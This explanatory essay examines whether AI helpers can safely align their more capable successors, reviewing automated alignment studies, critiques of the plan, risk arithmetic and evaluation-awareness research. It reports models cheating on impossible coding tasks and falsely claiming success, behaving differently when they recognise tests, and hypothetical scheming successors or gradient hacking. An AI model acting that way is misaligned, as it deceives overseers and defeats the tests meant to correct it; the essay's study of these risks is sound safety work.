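Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something closer to a helper's everyday work. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour and checked the results on three to five benchmarks, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

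For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. So a remedy can still work on a somewhat larger model, but even the larger models were much weaker than Opus 4.8.

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for reducing a failure. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that rapid trial and error works than that the agents understand alignment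 more deeply.

In another experiment, the helper was slightly weaker than the model it was aligning. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 158. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% in simulated audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

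This is a real but very small step from Agent N to Agent N+1, and it succeeded. But the audit already covered the ten failures and reported a score after each attempt, so Sonnet 5 did not have to discover what might be wrong with its successor.

According to the study, some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so the agents have nothing to improve against. Fixing ten known failures also seems unlikely to fix an eleventh. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised well even for the failure that benchmark was meant to measure, and reducing one failure can make another worse.

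The study's proposed remedy is to train a forecaster on the history of AI models. It would learn to predict the new failures of generation N+1 from what was known at generation N, including how the model was trained and what had gone wrong before. This addresses the second premise directly. But there have been few generations to learn from. The record also includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so a forecaster could do well on it and still miss failures that stay hidden.

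### Too weak to help, or too dangerous to trust?

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that any AI would be suitable for solving the alignment problem. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that "a merely human-level AI wouldn't be able to solve the problem either", and that an honest one would admit it. They think solving it would take an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI until the problem is solved. The LessWrong discussion *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* similarly separates whether an AI could do this work from whether people could safely use it to do so.

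The dilemma assumes that AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough for alignment research. Christiano disputed this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, three years before the book came out. He expected AI to generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest improvements well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time AI could double that pace, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He admitted that this "doesn't make the problem go away", because if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would.

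The Anthropic experiments support the first half of Christiano's claim. AI systems now do useful alignment research, and on some narrow problems their results are better than what people produced in the time they had. But the experiments involved finding a better training method for a known failure, which is different from what Soares and Yudkowsky say a human-level AI would be unable to do.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, replied to the book in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). Clymer thinks developers need an AI they can trust with machine-learning research that would take a person about a year, not one smarter than every genius, and they could run many copies of it. Ten thousand copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed, could do more in months than the field has done so far. These copies would then start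 the bootstrapping chain by building a slightly more capable successor.

Clymer also explains how an AI that can handle one-year tasks might train a successor for two-year tasks. Many copies of the AI could work together to grade one answer. Or the AI could set questions it already has the answers to, such as forecasts of past events, and grade a successor that doesn't have them. This is a sensible way for a weaker system to teach a stronger one, but like the weak-to-strong experiments, it only works if someone has the answers.

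The more general worry is that people who can't do alignment research themselves will train AI to repeat their mistakes. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer attributes this "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry to Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

Clymer's argument also depends on each step being about as hard as the last. A commenter on the reply to the book argued that different levels of capability bring different kinds of problem, and that learning to prevent one kind may not help much with the next. For example, an AI that doesn't make up facts is a better overseer for it, but that hardly helps it stop a successor from flattering users. Clymer answers that the work AIs put into oversight will grow along with their capabilities. That helps if more searching would find the failure, but ten thousand copies of one model may well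 share the same blind spot, in which case the extra work wouldn't help.

Clymer says an AI that takes over safety work should be more capable than the researchers it replaces at everything the job requires, and at least as trustworthy. Such an AI would only have to foresee failures better than people would, and could still miss some. This standard is reasonable if the successor will exist either way. Soares and Yudkowsky would reject the comparison with human researchers, because they think developers shouldn't build the successor at all.

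Clymer has suggested checking the first half of the standard by removing a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and asking the model to rediscover the results. This would also test the second premise better than any experiment so far. For example, developers could ask a model that has read nothing written since 2024 what might happen if they trained a much larger model to write insecure code. If it described emergent misalignment without any hint, it would have foreseen a failure that surprised the people who discovered it. If it didn't, developers would have a reason to doubt its reassurances about a successor.

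## Would an unforeseen failure be caught in time?

Engineers rarely foresee every fault in a new design, so they build it, see what goes wrong and change it. If AI developers can do the same with each successor, an AI helper's poor foresight does little more than delay them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that people probably survive if trial and error can handle alignment, and he concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where it can't.

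### How trial and error breaks down

A sudden leap in capability, such as the sharp left turn, might leave no time for a second attempt, and a deceptive AI would hide the problems that need fixing. Wentworth mentions both, but puts more weight on ordinary breakdowns that can happen without either.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive rewards developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently while the dashboard improves. He argues that learning from human feedback hides problems in the same way, even in a model too weak to plan a deception.

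Other problems stay hidden because nobody asks about them. Wentworth imagines someone who uses a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator and then shares the plans online. The generator works perfectly in testing, but the design is easy to turn into a bomb. Anyone could have learned this by asking the model, but nobody did.

A developer could routinely ask the helper what might go wrong, which would catch the problem with the fusion generator. This would help less in Wentworth's example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from manure, coal and brimstone. An AI could warn the lord that the powder will explode. But if a second AI said the enemy was performing a ritual to see distant places, the lord wouldn't know enough chemistry to tell which was right, and could find out only by mixing the explosive himself. A helper might therefore correctly foresee a failure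 and still not persuade anyone to fix it.

Some harms are also slow to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the damage became clear only after decades of large-scale use. If a chain of AIs produces a new generation every few months, no generation can be tested for that long before the next one is built.

One reader replied that feedback comes in degrees, and that researchers can sometimes restate a problem to test toy solutions. This is true of most failures so far. When the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cheated in unexpected ways, the researchers soon found out.

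### Research that looks right

Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) applies this to the bootstrapping plan. He expects the most likely disaster to begin with "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In his scenario, a company asks its first very useful AI how to align superintelligence and gets a plausible answer. The company can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so it accepts it and lets the AI improve itself.

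Even though no one in this scenario is scheming, asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might not help. Wentworth thinks it is much easier to find arguments that satisfy a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem, so a search for convincing answers will find those arguments before it finds a solution.

He thinks adding more generations doesn't remove the difficulty. The last AI before superintelligence has to work out how to align superintelligence. The one before it has to produce a successor that is both safe and able to do that work, and so on back to the present. Each AI in the chain therefore has to pass on good research judgement, which is harder to test for than good behaviour.

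Wentworth offers a story rather than measurements, but current models do oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could tell that any reported success was false because they knew the tasks were impossible. A developer who asks whether a new alignment method will work on a successor has no known answer to check against.

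Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding what an honesty test on a current model implies about a future one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

Human scientists make such errors too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, partly because developers train AI on human approval. AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI can also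 produce far more research than people have time to read.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but nobody has yet measured how large it is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to measure it. AI agents could continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that evaluators can check the agents' conclusions against the right ones. Or one team could use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

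### Ten studies with one assumption

A collection of sound studies can support a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make all ten wrong.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the prior probability that the successor is scheming is 20%. Each study always reassures if the successor is not scheming, and reassures half the time if it is. All ten reassure. If the studies are independent,

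P(scheming | ten reassuring studies) = (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case all ten studies reassure whatever the successor is like. The probability that a scheming successor passes all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that the successor is scheming becomes

(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025.

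The risk is 2.5%, about a hundred times the first estimate, even though none of the studies' experiments contains a mistake. Ten more studies of the same kind would lower the risk only to 2.4%, while cutting the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 0.3%. A helper that can run thousands of experiments would therefore do best to work on the assumptions the studies share.

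To do that, someone has to notice the assumption, and a new capability can make a safe assumption false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If Agent N+1 learns to do this, every paper that assumed it was impossible fails at the same time. Agent N might have had good reason for that assumption, since no earlier model could hack gradients.

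### Where checking is easier than generating

Leike claims that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, which, if true, would answer many of these worries. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano made the same argument about almost every field of research and development. For example, people who could never have designed a faster chip can measure its speed.

The argument works well for claims that a test or a proof can settle, and for most reports of a specific flaw. If a helper finds a prompt that makes the successor lie, anyone can run the prompt. But vouching for a successor means claiming that it has no serious flaw, and no single test can confirm that. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the same problem in everyday research, where a person can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing something specific, but can't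 check its claim that the analysis looks good.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by the tools available for checking it. Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to check. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count under this definition because physicists could test its predictions.

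Carlsmith proposes using empirical alignment research as a step toward the conceptual kind. Developers would first try to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build one without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. The MVP would then work on the conceptual problems.

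He also expects the market to help somewhat, since companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. But that help might come too late in an intelligence explosion, and mistakes in other fields may do less harm. He expects superintelligence to add difficulties, such as a greater ability to interfere with the evidence from behavioural tests. The third premise would still apply to an MVP, though the MVP would handle the problem more skilfully than people would.

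The hard-to-check part of alignment may also be larger than it looks. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work, which means making a particular AI more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research. By that definition, designing the benchmarks for Anthropic's experiments was conceptual research, even though agents did the rest of the work.

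Cotton-Barratt argues that automated experiments will probably arrive without any special effort, because they take the same skills as research that makes AI more capable, but that good measures of alignment may not. If developers know more about how to train a model well than about how to measure the result, raising the best available score could leave the model less aligned than following their best guess about training. Direct work might still produce a safe model, but he thinks it will be hard to be confident of that without better conceptual research, so developers would have to ask again with each new generation whether the old techniques still work.

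### Tests that the successor recognises

Developers can also test the successor itself instead of relying on theory. Testing works less well if the successor can tell a test from real use and acts differently in each.

Recent models often recognise tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. The agents met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle while working on long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

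A test is unreliable if its result depends on what the model guesses the test is for, and a scheming successor would have a strong incentive to guess correctly. This is a problem even when a model behaves better in real use than in tests, though that is less alarming than the reverse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the more worrying pattern in a small experiment that gave Anthropic's models an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, anyone who had tested only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that such a line hardly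 matters, which is not true of Fable 5.2.

Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to look for test awareness in its models' internal states, and a judge scores whether a model's recognition of a test is connected to a concrete choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how much to discount a good result.

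OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour. Monitoring and audits are more likely than fixed tests to find a failure that nobody foresaw. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

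### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every step in the chain has an independent 2% chance of a dangerous failure that all the checks miss. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Supporters of the plan often recommend smaller steps, so that each helper is closer to its successor. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps to 40, so it lowers the total risk only if the risk per step falls by more than about half. The total rises to 45% if the risk per step is 1.5%, stays at 33% if it is 1%, and drops to 18% if it is 0.5%.

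Which of these is realistic depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes mostly from the gap between helper and successor, the risk per step could fall by much more than half, and smaller steps would be well worth taking. If it comes from particular thresholds of capability, smaller steps would leave the total risk about the same.

The 33% also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same blind spot recurs in every generation, misses tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one miss is lower for the same risk per step. As Leike pointed out, people can also go back and retrain with a better technique, so a miss that a later helper discovers in time need not be fatal.

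### A helper that declines to vouch

A strong reply to the blind-spot objection is that a helper doesn't need to foresee particular failures. It could report that it doesn't understand the successor well enough to vouch for it, and developers could wait. Similarly, a building inspector who can't follow the plans for an unusual bridge can refuse to sign without knowing how it might collapse.

A refusal would make developers aware of a blind spot. In the overall safety assessment, the helper could also express its doubts by giving a higher probability of scheming.

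Developers could look for reasons to stop without knowing what the failure is. They could ask the helper to predict the successor's behaviour on thousands of new tasks, and treat unexpected errors as a reason to stop. They could also check whether the helper can follow the successor's research, and whether the successor's abilities fall outside the range in which anyone has tested the alignment methods.

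If a helper in the invented chain above refused to vouch for half of the successors whose failures would otherwise be missed, the risk per step would fall from 2% to 1%, and the total risk over 20 steps from 33% to 18%. The helper would have to be selective, because refusing every time would amount to a ban on new models. Even refusing 10% of safe successors would raise about two false alarms over the chain, and each would make the next refusal easier to ignore.

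The reply works best when the successor seems strange to the helper, and less well when it only seems familiar. A successor might behave exactly as the helper predicts on thousands of tasks but differently in the one situation where a new ability matters, leaving the helper confident and wrong. Training may make this worse, because people tend to reward finished, confident work, and a model that learns from their approval may learn not to admit when a task is beyond its ability. Developers could reward justified refusals instead, but to know which refusals are justified, they would need successors whose hidden failures they had planted or already found.

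Developers also have to heed the refusal, possibly while a competitor goes ahead. OpenAI's failure to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised is a discouraging precedent. Carlsmith thinks restraint in building more capable AI is extremely important even if alignment research is automated successfully.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the company's own models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It bases this judgment on the company's experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

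The blind-spot objection casts doubt on evidence from experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its list of limitations, which says that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

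Anthropic thinks that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that is pervasive. Its confidence therefore rests more on the belief that its models don't have pervasive hidden misalignment than on its ability to contain the damage if they do.
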